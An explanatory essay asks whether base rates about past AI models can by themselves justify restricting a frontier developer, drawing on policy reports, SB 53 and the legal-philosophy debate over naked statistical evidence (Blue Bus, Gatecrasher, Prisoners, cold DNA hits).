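# Can base rates alone justify regulating frontier AI developers?

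## What a base-rate argument about frontier AI is

A base-rate argument draws a conclusion about one case from what is usually true of similar cases. Insurers argue this way when they use the accident records of similar drivers to price a policy for a driver they have never met. In AI policy, the argument is that a good share of earlier models turned out to be dangerous, so a new model may well be dangerous too, and the state should therefore restrict the company that built it. The argument does not require anyone to have examined the new model.

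Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model that nobody outside the company has tested. Its published scores on ordinary benchmarks match its rivals'. Outside testers found that four of the last ten comparably powerful models gave real help to an untrained person trying to make a biological weapon. If this is all the regulator knows, may the state act on it?

The company is invented, but real developers have faced a similar situation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with such weapons. The report calls the policymaker's predicament the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly but evidence about harm arrives slowly, so a government that acts early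 may impose useless or harmful rules, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### The terms

A *base rate* is how often a feature or outcome occurs in a class of cases, called the *reference class*. The company's regulator takes the last ten models of comparable power as the reference class and gets a base rate of four in ten. A report of a base rate should state both the class and the outcome, because changing either can change the number. "The developer could not rule out that the model gave a novice real help" is a weaker outcome than "the model gave a novice real help," and "somebody used the model in an attack" might have a rate of zero among the same ten models. A regulator who counted only the company's own last three models would also get a rate of zero if all three were harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates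 this reference class problem with someone who both smokes and exercises. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer, neither figure is obviously that person's risk.

For all that, base rates are evidence, and ignoring them is a known mistake, the base rate fallacy. The same encyclopedia entry gives a worked case. Blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and an expert testifies that 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. It is tempting to conclude that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. But suppose that before the test the chance was only 1%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

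0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. So nobody sensible disputes that the regulator should take notice of the four earlier models. The dispute is over what they entitle the regulator to do.

A *generic risk argument* is an argument for restriction that applies equally to every member of a class. "Models this capable can help novices build weapons, so this one needs a licence" is an example, since a regulator could send it to any frontier company without changing a word. *Model-specific evidence* is evidence about one model, such as a test in which that model guided a novice through a dangerous procedure. It is the AI version of what lawyers call individualized evidence, such as a witness who saw the defendant at the scene. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of language models, points out that a rule covers a whole class of models, while an audit shows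 only that one model met the rule on one date. If someone alters the model after the audit, the evidence is out of date, even though the model is still subject to the rule.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as GPT-5 was in 2025, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines frontier models as highly capable models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. It uses "could" rather than "do" because many of the duties it proposes would bind a developer before anyone knows what its model can do. That is reasonable in a proposal, but it builds a generic risk argument into the definition, since anyone who grants that a model is "frontier" in this sense has already granted that it may be dangerous. The first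 definition avoids this problem. Legislators tend to want something they can measure, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models largely by the computing power used to train them (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce evidence or to convince the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if it fails. If there is no evidence, the company may release its model when the regulator bears the burden, but not when the company does. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil suits, it must show that the claim is more likely true than not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who put numbers on legal standards read the civil standard as a probability above 0.5, the intermediate "clear and convincing" standard as roughly 0.75 to 0.8, and proof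 beyond reasonable doubt as about 0.95. Many lawyers reject such numbers altogether.

One way to derive a threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible errors. If *p* is the probability that the accusation is true, a decision against the accused is justified when

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > cost of wrongly condemning ÷ cost of wrongly clearing.

If a wrongful ban and a wrongful release are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5; if a wrongful ban is nine times as bad, it is 0.9. If the regulator must prove that the new model is dangerous, four in ten falls short of the civil standard. By the same formula, it would be enough only if a wrongful release were more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful ban. But the regulator might instead have to prove that the model carries a substantial risk of being dangerous. Four in ten supports that claim quite well, provided that the ten models are the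 right ones to count. People who argue about base rates often have different claims in mind without noticing.

### Three arguments that go by the same name

Writers on AI risk use "base rate", "reference class" and "outside view" loosely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* says people now use "outside view" for many different practices, and recommends dropping the term. The first practice it lists is the original one, reference class forecasting, which means computing the probability of an event from how often similar events occurred in similar situations. Much of what people describe in these terms involves no such calculation. For example, the forum post *Warning shots a theory* objects that people compare AI with a bad "reference class", since a single AI incident could kill everyone. That may be a fair objection to the comparison, but it isn't about how often something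 happens.

Strictly speaking, a base rate is an observed frequency among past models. Someone must have tested those models, or recorded what happened after their release, and counted the results.

Analogies between AI and other things are a different kind of argument from base rates, even when they include numbers. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, asks what share of species go extinct because a newly capable species arises, and uses among other data the share of large animals that died out shortly after humans arrived. Applying that count to AI requires judging that superhuman AI would stand to people roughly as people stood to those animals, and the count provides no evidence for that judgement. Freitas Groff acknowledges the difficulty, grading the classes by credibility and marking some down by intuition. As a rough test, an argument is an analogy if the new case differs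 from the old ones more than they differ from one another. By that test, earlier language models can probably supply a base rate for a new one, but it's hard to see how mammals could.

The third family consists of theoretical arguments and expert forecasts. When Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulation in 2023, they said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have the severe capabilities they had in mind, so by their own account the observed frequency was about zero. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and that capabilities spread fast. These reasons may be good, and they apply to every frontier model alike, but they don't come from a count of dangerous models.

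Forecasts look more like base rates because they are given as percentages. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, participants spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* classes these figures as "subjective" estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. It distinguishes them from inductive estimates, which rest on past observations, and deductive estimates, which rest on a model of how the world works. Estimates of asteroid risk can combine induction and deduction, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. The essay argues that AI offers no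 comparable physics and that human extinction through AI has no reference class.

That objection is about extinction, and it does not directly apply to the company with the untested model, because people have tested ten comparable models. The regulator lacks a frequency for the next step, from a model's ability to help a novice to an actual attack. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. They describe the evidence on AI risks in general as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for several others. A typical argument for restricting a frontier developer will therefore start from a base rate and end with theory. It helps to know where it switches, because the theoretical part may need a different defence.

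### From a report to a ban

Regulation can mean very different measures. Disclosure duties are among the lightest. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), California's SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before they make a new frontier model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. A company can do all of this and still release any model it likes. Testing duties are more demanding. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to assess each model for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts examine it before release.

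Heavier measures apply to the release itself. The state may require a licence or set conditions, such as additional training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes regulating training, so that only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The heaviest measures are a ban on releasing a model and an order to shut down one that people already use. Most of these measures can be either a general rule that binds every member of a class or an order to one named company.

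Regulation can range from a duty to report to a ban, so the question of whether base rates justify "regulation" has no useful answer. If the untested model is in fact harmless, a duty to report will have taken up some staff time, while a ban will have deprived the company of its product and customers of whatever they would have done with it. The regulator also learns more from a duty to test, which produces the missing evidence about the specific model, than from a ban, which by itself produces none.

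Public health officials face a similar range of options. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Policy process and practice* presents an "intervention ladder" on which more intrusive measures need stronger justification, and adds that a measure lacking robust evidence should be accompanied by a programme to gather it. *Snakes and ladders* argues that the ladder is not a useful model for policy decisions and is likely to produce poor ones. AI policies can still be roughly ordered from reports to bans, clearly enough to reason with. The order is not strict, since a permanent testing regime for every developer might burden the industry more than a month's delay for one.

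Measures also differ in what they target. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes rules about how people use AI from rules about the models. Rules about use affect users first, though they can also hurt developers by deterring customers. It criticizes rules about models because powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so their abilities and risks increasingly come from the whole system and the computing power that runs it. If that is right, a reference class of models alone may leave out part of what makes a system dangerous.

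### What "alone" excludes

Acting on base rates alone means acting without evidence about the danger of the specific model, such as test results, incidents it caused, an employee's warning, or an admission by the developer. On the strictest reading, it also means setting aside theory and forecasts and relying only on the count of past cases. Few people argue for restrictions on that basis alone. The practical dispute is usually about generic risk arguments, whether they come from base rates, theory or forecasts.

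In a base-rate argument, the regulator may still consider how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the restriction would be, since without such judgements no frequency, however high, could justify doing anything. The regulator must also know enough about the model to place it in the class, which makes the line between base rates and individualized evidence less sharp than it looks. Each further fact about the model, such as that it shares its training data with two of the four dangerous models, picks out a narrower reference class, and with enough such facts the class has one member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same problem in law, where courts have long hesitated to decide cases on statistics about a group. Even an eyewitness's description only places the defendant among the people who fit it. A workable test is whether the regulator could make the same argument,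 unchanged, against every other model in the class. By that test, a company's refusal to admit testers whom its rivals admit would count as individualized evidence, though weak.

There are three positions on what the state may do in such a case. The first requires evidence about the particular model before the state restricts its developer. This is a strict form of "evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes advocates of such policy as wanting to hold regulation to a high standard of evidence, and warns against setting the bar too high.

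The precautionary position is that generic grounds are enough to justify regulation when the possible harm is catastrophic and its likelihood is uncertain. An essay in Lawfare defends a version based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

On the remaining view, the developer bears the burden of proof, and the state can withhold permission to release a model without showing anything about it. The developer might meet that burden with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

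## Why courts hesitate to decide a case on statistics alone

Legal scholars use the term *naked statistical evidence* for a base rate offered without any evidence about the particular person or event. Few of them deny that it can make an accusation likely, but they are puzzled that a verdict based on it can seem wrong even when the probability is as high as the standard of proof seems to require. In *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, the philosopher Lewis Ross surveys the attempts to explain why. Most of the debate centers on a handful of imaginary cases.

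### Prisoners, Gatecrasher and Blue Bus

In 1979, the law professor Charles Nesson devised a hypothetical case known as Prisoners. Twenty-five prisoners are exercising in a yard when 24 of them attack and kill the only guard. Nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. A prosecutor picks one of the 25 at random and charges him. The probability that he is guilty is 24/25, or 96%. That is just above the 95% often used as the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, yet hardly anyone thinks he should go to prison on this evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, 99 of 100 prisoners take part, and a conviction still seems no more justified. If this evidence were enough, the prosecutor could also convict every prisoner in the yard, knowing that one of them was innocent.

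The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the gatecrasher hypothetical in 1977. Of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, only 499 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organizers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The chance that he owes it is 501 in 1,000, which just satisfies the civil standard of "more likely than not". If that is enough, the organizers can sue all 1,000 and win every time, and 499 people will pay twice. Ruling against everybody would be only slightly more accurate than ruling against nobody, with 499 mistakes instead of 501.

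In Blue Bus, which goes back to the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe in 1971, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees it. The Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest, so she sues Blue Bus. Accuracy counts for much more here. If a hundred victims in her position sued Blue Bus, a court that always ruled for them would be right about 80 times, and one that always dismissed their claims would be right about 20 times. But if the court always ruled for the victims, Blue Bus would pay for about 20 accidents that Red Bus caused, and Red Bus would pay for none.

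All three cases are a problem for *legal probabilism*, the view that to prove a claim is to show that its probability exceeds some threshold. In each case the probability is over the usual threshold, yet the verdict still seems wrong. Raising the threshold won't fix this, because adding prisoners to the yard can push the probability above any threshold short of certainty. A higher threshold would also exclude evidence that courts accept every day. Ross points out that they routinely convict on fallible evidence that, on reflection, we wouldn't always rate as 99% reliable. And if Mrs. Brown had found a witness who said "blue" and who was right about colours four times in five, the probability would still have been about 80%, but few people would object to her winning.

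### Smith v. Rapid Transit

Blue Bus is based on a real case. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She swerved to the right and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, which had the only franchise for a bus line on Main Street. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour run along that street, and she had been driving towards Winthrop Highlands. According to *The Case for Sensitivity*, a paper on statistical evidence, the parties agreed that the schedule was consistent with one of the company's buses being there at that time.

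The trial judge thought the evidence too weak for a jury to decide on, so he directed a verdict for the company. The state's highest court upheld him. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Justice Spalding (1945) called the ownership of the bus "a matter of conjecture", because the franchise did not keep private or chartered buses off the street. Perhaps "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim, he wrote, but that was not enough. Borrowing an example from an earlier Massachusetts decision, he wrote that a court can't find that a particular man died of something other than cancer just because only a minority of men die of it. Smith needed evidence that could give the tribunal an "actual belief" in her claim, even if some doubts remained.

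The statistical evidence was weaker than in the Blue Bus hypothetical, though scholars often treat the decision as a real example of it. Nobody gave the court a percentage, and the opinion mentions no evidence about how often chartered buses used Main Street at night. Spalding granted only that the chances "perhaps" favoured Smith "somewhat". One can therefore agree with the result and still think that a plaintiff with a solid figure of 80% should win.

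This narrow reading fits a suggestion by the legal scholar David Kaye, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. Kaye argues that when a plaintiff offers only a statistic, the court should find the lack of other evidence suspicious and lower its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Dale Nance similarly thinks that a defendant should win if evidence one would expect at trial is missing. A plaintiff like Smith might have asked which drivers were on duty that night. But the suggestion doesn't help in Prisoners or Gatecrasher, where by stipulation there is no more evidence to find and nobody is to blame for that.

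Under the broader "actual belief" test, even a very good statistic could fail if the jury remained unconvinced. Not every judge accepts this test. Ross quotes Lord Prosser, who observed in the Scottish case of *Dingley v Chief Constable, Strathclyde Police* (1998) that civil courts treat what they find probable as "proved". The test also leaves open the main question of why the figure of 80% of the town's buses shouldn't produce the belief it requires.

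### What mock jurors do

The psychologist Gary Wells based a series of experiments on Blue Bus and published them in 1992 as *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability*. Participants acted as jurors in a suit brought by Mrs. Prob, a colour-blind woman whose dog had been killed by a bus. Only two companies, Blue Bus and Gray Bus, used the road. Wells told the jurors to decide by the preponderance of the evidence, the American name for the civil standard. He asked each juror for a verdict and for the probability that a blue bus had killed the dog. The evidence differed between groups, but it always supported a probability of 80%.

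One group heard that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Another heard from an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away, who had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. Records showed that the attendant wrote "blue" for 20% of grey buses and "grey" for 20% of blue ones, according to the wording reproduced in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010).

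*The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999) describes another pair of versions, in which an official compared tyre tracks from the scene with all ten of each company's buses. In one, he testified that the tracks matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey. In the other, he said he believed a blue bus had killed the dog, based on a matching method that was correct 80% of the time.

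| What the jurors heard | Probability they stated | Share who ruled against Blue Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bus has 80% of the traffic | about 80% | about 8% |
| Attendant, right 80% of the time, logged a blue bus | about 80% | about 67% |
| Tracks match eight blue buses and two grey ones | near 80% | under 20% |
| Official believes it was a blue bus, by a method right 80% of the time | near 80% | nearly 70% |

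So jurors who agreed about the probability and had the same instructions gave very different verdicts. Wells concluded that people don't simply compare a probability with a threshold. Misunderstanding or disbelief doesn't explain why jurors rejected the statistic either, since they repeated the 80% figure when he asked.

His own explanation was that jurors ask whether their view of what happened would affect their view of the evidence. If they conclude that a grey bus killed the dog, they must also conclude that the official who named a blue one was wrong. But Blue Bus has 80% of the traffic whichever bus did it, so jurors set the traffic figure aside.

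Niedermeier, with Norbert Kerr and Lawrence Messé, proposed instead that jurors hesitate to rule against a defendant when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent. When the tracks completely matched eight blue buses and two grey ones, 25% of their jurors ruled against Blue Bus. When the tracks partially matched one bus of each colour, with an 80% chance that the blue one had made them, 47% did. In both versions, jurors put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%. In a later experiment, jurors became much less willing to rule against the company when a defence lawyer merely raised the possibility that a second bus had driven over the tracks.

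Tripp reports that a computer program's conclusion persuaded jurors as well as a human expert's did, so a preference for human witnesses can't explain the hesitation to rely on statistics. The ease of imagining another culprit only partly explained the verdicts. In a further experiment by Niedermeier with 72 students, some first read how a later vehicle can obscure tyre tracks. The liability rates in the two groups were 24% and 39%, a difference in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

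Tripp calls the jurors' behaviour a "grave error in judgment". Many philosophers take the same behaviour as a sign that proof involves more than probability. The experiments can't settle who is right, but they give philosophers some reason for caution. If a lawyer can weaken a case by describing a second bus for which there is no evidence, at least part of the jurors' reluctance comes from something courts should ignore.

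### DNA matches as a test case

The imaginary cases have a real counterpart in the *cold hit*, where police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and it matches someone they had no other reason to suspect. In an example from Ross, a stranger commits a sexual assault in a secluded park, the victim cannot describe him, and the only evidence is a DNA match with an error probability of one in ten million. A forensic scientist can give the court only an estimate like this, because an unrelated person might match by chance.

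Ross finds no legal consensus on such cases. Some American appeals courts have accepted a cold hit, a match found by searching a DNA database, as enough for a conviction without corroborating evidence. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, casual contact could not explain the DNA, and the chance that it came from someone else was one in a quintillion. The judge held such evidence "legally sufficient to support a guilty verdict".

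If one unrelated person in ten million shares a DNA profile, a country of 60 million people has about six of them besides the culprit. With no other evidence, a suspect who matches might be only one of seven equally likely candidates, which is a far weaker case than the prosecutor has in Prisoners. If the figure is one in a quintillion, almost certainly no unrelated person on earth matches, and the remaining risks are a laboratory mistake, an innocent transfer or a close relative. A cold hit can therefore be weak evidence or as strong as evidence gets, and anyone who wants to exclude naked statistics has to decide whether to exclude the strong hits too.

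### Would the evidence have been different?

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that statistics lack the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. A blue bus can cause a witness to report a blue bus, but an accident has no effect on who owns the town's buses. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher developed a related idea in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false. If a red bus had hit Mrs. Brown, a good witness would probably not have said "blue", but Blue Bus would still have owned 80% of the buses. Wells attributed similar reasoning to his jurors.

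The account also explains why courts can accept cold hits. If the suspect had not committed the assault, the DNA at the scene would have come from someone else, and the search would almost certainly not have produced his name. Accepting a strong match is therefore consistent with rejecting the evidence in Prisoners.

The sensitivity account does less well with Gatecrasher, at least with Cohen's numbers, where 499 of 1,000 spectators paid. Suppose the organizers sue a spectator who did not pay. If he had paid, 500 people would have paid, the chance that he owed money would have been exactly one half, and the organizers would have lost. The verdict against him is therefore technically sensitive, but it looks no fairer for that. This result is a quirk of the numbers and disappears if only 100 people paid, but one ticket can hardly make the difference between a good verdict and a bad one.

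Ross raises a more general difficulty for sensitivity. If several convincing witnesses all mistakenly say that the defendant did it, and nothing points the other way, a court that believes them gets the facts wrong but seems to do its job properly. Yet a false verdict can never be sensitive, because the court reached it even though it was false. Even a true verdict can fail the test if, unknown to everybody, the witness was colour-blind. A defender of sensitivity could reply that courts should judge kinds of evidence rather than single verdicts, and should prefer the kinds that usually lead to true verdicts. That seems sensible, but it makes sensitivity a rule of thumb that has exceptions.

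Some philosophers prefer to ask whether a verdict is *safe*, meaning that the court could not easily have been wrong. The verdict in Blue Bus is not safe, because a red bus could easily have come by instead. But on the usual definition, whatever actually happens counts as something that could easily have happened. A false verdict is therefore never safe, so this test has the same problem with mistaken witnesses.

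A mathematical relative of the sensitivity account uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Wells's weigh-station attendant logs "blue" for 80% of blue buses and 20% of grey ones, so his entry has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the two colours were equally likely beforehand, his entry makes the odds 4 to 1 that the bus was blue, a probability of 80%. In the traffic version, the odds start at 4 to 1 because that is the ratio of blue to grey traffic. The traffic figures would be the same whichever bus hit the dog, so on this analysis their likelihood ratio is 1 and they add nothing. The evidence-law scholar Edward Cheng has proposed that courts compare how well the two parties' stories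 account for the evidence. A plaintiff with only traffic figures would then lose.

The likelihood ratio neatly separates the two kinds of 80%, but a court that looked only at the ratio could make bad mistakes. Suppose the attendant logs a blue bus on a road where 99% of the buses are grey. The odds that the bus was blue are then 4 × 1/99, or about 4 to 100, so it was almost certainly grey despite his entry. The court would still hold Blue Bus liable, committing the base rate fallacy. Christian Dahlman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, also disputes that the ratio for naked statistics is 1. He argues that it is significantly higher on plausible assumptions.

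### What people would do if statistics were enough

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argue that deciding cases on statistics alone can weaken people's incentive to obey the law. Imagine a spectator at the gate who knows that courts decide suits against gatecrashers by counting tickets. If most of the crowd doesn't pay, he will lose a suit whether or not he pays, so the threat of one gives him no reason to pay. If the court needs a witness who saw him climb the fence, he can protect himself by buying a ticket. In their view, a legal system shouldn't accept more crime or more wrong verdicts merely to satisfy a theory of knowledge, so they don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake.

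This account explains why a court might refuse even an accurate statistic. It also allows courts to rely on cold hits, since people can avoid leaving their DNA at crime scenes by not committing crimes. Richard Posner, a judge and leading figure in the economic study of law, made a different point about incentives in 1973. If Blue Bus must pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus because it is the largest company, the law penalizes it for being large.

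Posner's point doesn't apply to Prisoners or Gatecrasher, since neither involves a business trying to grow. It also doesn't explain Wells's tyre-track version, in which the companies had ten buses each and jurors still wouldn't hold Blue Bus liable. The argument of Enoch, Spectre and Fisher covers more cases, but it works less well for events that nobody foresaw. If the attack in the yard broke out in seconds, no prisoner was calculating how many others would join in. A policy about such cases would hardly affect anyone's behaviour, yet convicting a man at random still seems wrong.

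Refusing to decide cases on statistics alone also weakens the incentive to be careful. If victims who can't identify the bus that injured them never recover anything, lawsuits give bus companies little reason to drive carefully at one in the morning.

### Knowledge, special explanations and relevant alternatives

Other philosophers look for what a court's grounds for its verdict lack when it relies on statistics alone. They usually compare the case to a lottery. Someone who holds one ticket in a million is almost certain to lose, but most people would say she doesn't know she has lost until she hears the result. Once she reads the winning number in a newspaper, she does know, even though newspapers sometimes print the wrong number.

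Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that legal proof requires knowledge, though she allows that one can know that something is probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view is that a civil plaintiff wins if the jurors are at least 50% confident in the claim and their confidence amounts to knowledge. A criminal conviction requires the jurors to know that the defendant is extremely likely to be guilty, or simply that he is guilty. Since statistics alone don't yield such knowledge, a high probability isn't enough. This account has the advantage of keeping a role for probability in legal proof while explaining why probability can fall short.

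A cold DNA hit is a good test of Moss's account. If a ticket holder can't know that she has lost a lottery with ten million tickets, it's unclear how a jury can know that a suspect left the DNA when the chance of a coincidence is also one in ten million. Moss could reply that the suspect's profile, unlike the lottery odds, is evidence about him, but that reply relies on the distinction between statistical and individualized evidence, which her account was meant to explain.

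Martin Smith holds that statistics alone never give a claim *normic support*, which evidence provides when the falsity of the claim would call for a special explanation. In an example that Ross adapts from him, looters and customers take 100 televisions from a shop during a riot, and the shop's records show that someone bought one of them. The police stop Joel as he carries one of the 100 down the street. He is 99% likely to be a looter, but if he turns out to be the customer, no special explanation is needed, because somebody had to be. If a guard had testified that he saw Joel climb out through the window with the television, Joel's innocence would mean that the guard either lied or mistook someone else for Joel, which is the kind of explanation Smith has in mind.

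This may be the best description of what feels wrong about the yard and the rodeo, but its implications for DNA are harder to accept. A chance match needs no more explanation than a lottery win, and Smith classes cold hits with naked statistics. On his view, a court would have to acquit where some American courts convict. The weigh-station attendant is wrong one time in five, yet his log does provide normic support, because if he wrote down the wrong colour, there must be some reason why. The theory therefore ranks his log above a DNA match with an error rate of one in ten million. A defendant who wants to avoid a mistaken conviction would surely prefer the opposite ranking.

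Georgi Gardiner proposes that proof means ruling out the relevant alternatives, which she defines as "those error possibilities that cannot be properly ignored". A stricter standard of proof makes more alternatives relevant. In Blue Bus, the possibility that a red bus did it is plainly relevant, and the ownership figures don't rule it out. In the riot case, someone bought a television, and nothing rules out that it was Joel. The account resembles trial practice, where the defence suggests another story and the prosecution tries to rule it out.

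Much depends on how a court decides which alternatives it may ignore. If it must take seriously the possibility that a DNA match is coincidental, no cold hit is enough for a conviction, however unlikely a coincidence is. If it may ignore that possibility because it is so improbable, the conviction rests on probability after all, and it's hard to see why a large enough prison yard wouldn't justify one too. Gardiner could appeal to some other feature of the case, but she would then need to show that it matters for some reason besides giving the answer people want.

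### Fairness to the individual

Another objection is that a statistical verdict treats the defendant as a sample from a group. The one innocent prisoner chose not to join the attack, and the court gives that choice no weight. Many people find this disrespectful in a way that an ordinary mistake by a witness is not.

The legal scholar Daniel Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, rejects several moral objections of this type. He observes that the 4% risk of error in Prisoners is obvious. An eyewitness may well be wrong more often than that, but nobody can calculate how often, so the risk attracts less attention. He doesn't think a difference in how obvious the risk is justifies a strong moral distinction. He also rejects the claim that a legal system shouldn't convict people while openly admitting that it is uncertain of their guilt.

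The appeal to respect also doesn't explain why Wells's jurors were just as reluctant to rule against a bus company on statistics alone, since a company has no dignity to offend. If respect forbids treating people as members of groups, it would also rule out ordinary laws such as a minimum driving age. Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser defend generalization as a normal part of regulation.

A more persuasive objection concerns who bears the risk of error. Ross cites Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, who argue that using demographic statistics, such as those about race, exposes innocent members of a group to a higher risk of wrongful conviction than innocent people outside it. Ross thinks such concerns are enough to show that courts can't always rely on statistics. That seems right, but the objection doesn't explain the hesitation in Prisoners, where all 25 men face the same risk,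 or in Blue Bus.

### The case for accepting statistics

Every explanation for the courts' reluctance has a counterexample, so the reluctance itself may be a mistake. *Statistical Evidence* (Florida State University Law Review, 2022) argues that statistics alone should be sufficient for both criminal convictions and civil judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others who hold this view regard the preference for witnesses as a bias. Psychologists have found that eyewitness testimony and fingerprint identification are often unreliable and open to manipulation, so courts that accept them while rejecting better statistics will make more mistakes overall. The encyclopedia notes that few scholars defend this position, which would also require courts to convict a prisoner chosen at random from the yard if the number of prisoners there were large enough.

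Ross holds a more moderate view. In his survey he calls it implausible that bare statistics are always acceptable, but he distinguishes this from the claim that they are sometimes acceptable, and suggests that context may matter. For example, prosecutors struggle to secure convictions for sexual crimes, and a rule against cold hits would make this harder. In a later paper, Ross draws on lawsuits over asbestos and negligently marketed drugs to argue that courts sometimes ought to impose civil liability based on statistics alone, because refusing can wrong the victims.

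The best-known drug case is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell developed tumours because her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she couldn't identify the maker of her mother's pills. No company had a large enough market share to be the probable maker, so under the ordinary rule she would have recovered nothing. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each was liable for her damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

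Suppose a drug did a million dollars' worth of harm to each of 100 women, and one company sold 30% of the drug. The company would pay about $30 million in total under the *Sindell* rule, which is roughly the harm it did, but nothing under an all-or-nothing rule with a 50% threshold. The all-or-nothing rule would charge too much to the company in Blue Bus, which has 80% of the buses but would pay for every accident.

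*Sindell* supports Ross's claim that it can be unjust to insist on individualized evidence, especially when the defendants' own product makes such evidence nearly impossible to get. It doesn't show that Mrs. Brown should win outright, because the makers of DES had all sold the same harmful drug, whereas one of the two bus companies did nothing wrong in her case. The court also divided the damages and gave each manufacturer a chance to clear itself. This solution doesn't carry over to criminal trials, where a prisoner who is 96% likely to be guilty must be either convicted or acquitted.

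Some scholars doubt that courts have the aversion that others are trying to explain. Shaviro thought that a general rule did prohibit verdicts based entirely on statistical evidence. In an exchange with him, Callen reports in *Cognitive Science and the Sufficiency of "Sufficiency of the Evidence" Tests* that he and Ronald Allen consider the idea of "naked" statistical evidence senseless. Their view has some force. Even in Blue Bus, the 80% figure is informative only if one assumes that the two companies' buses are equally likely to be on that road at that hour and equally likely to hit someone. Allen and Smiciklas (2022) later go further in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, denying that American law has any general aversion to statistical proof. They argue that even naked statistics can support a verdict if they meet the normal standards for evidence, above all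 reliability, and that strange hypothetical cases have misled philosophers.

Some famous decisions against statistical evidence look like objections to bad statistics. In 1964 a Los Angeles prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume the frequencies of six features, including that one man in ten was a black man with a beard, one man in four had a moustache, and one couple in a thousand was an interracial couple in a car. Multiplying the figures gave a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would have all six features, and a jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins, who had all six. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Nobody had obtained the figures by a reliable method, and multiplying them makes sense only if the features are independent, but men with beards often have moustaches too. Even if the calculation had been right, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy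 calculates that a prior probability of one in six million would have left the couple only about 70% likely to be guilty. *Smith v. Rapid Transit* can also look like a decision about poor evidence, because the court knew so little about other buses on Main Street.

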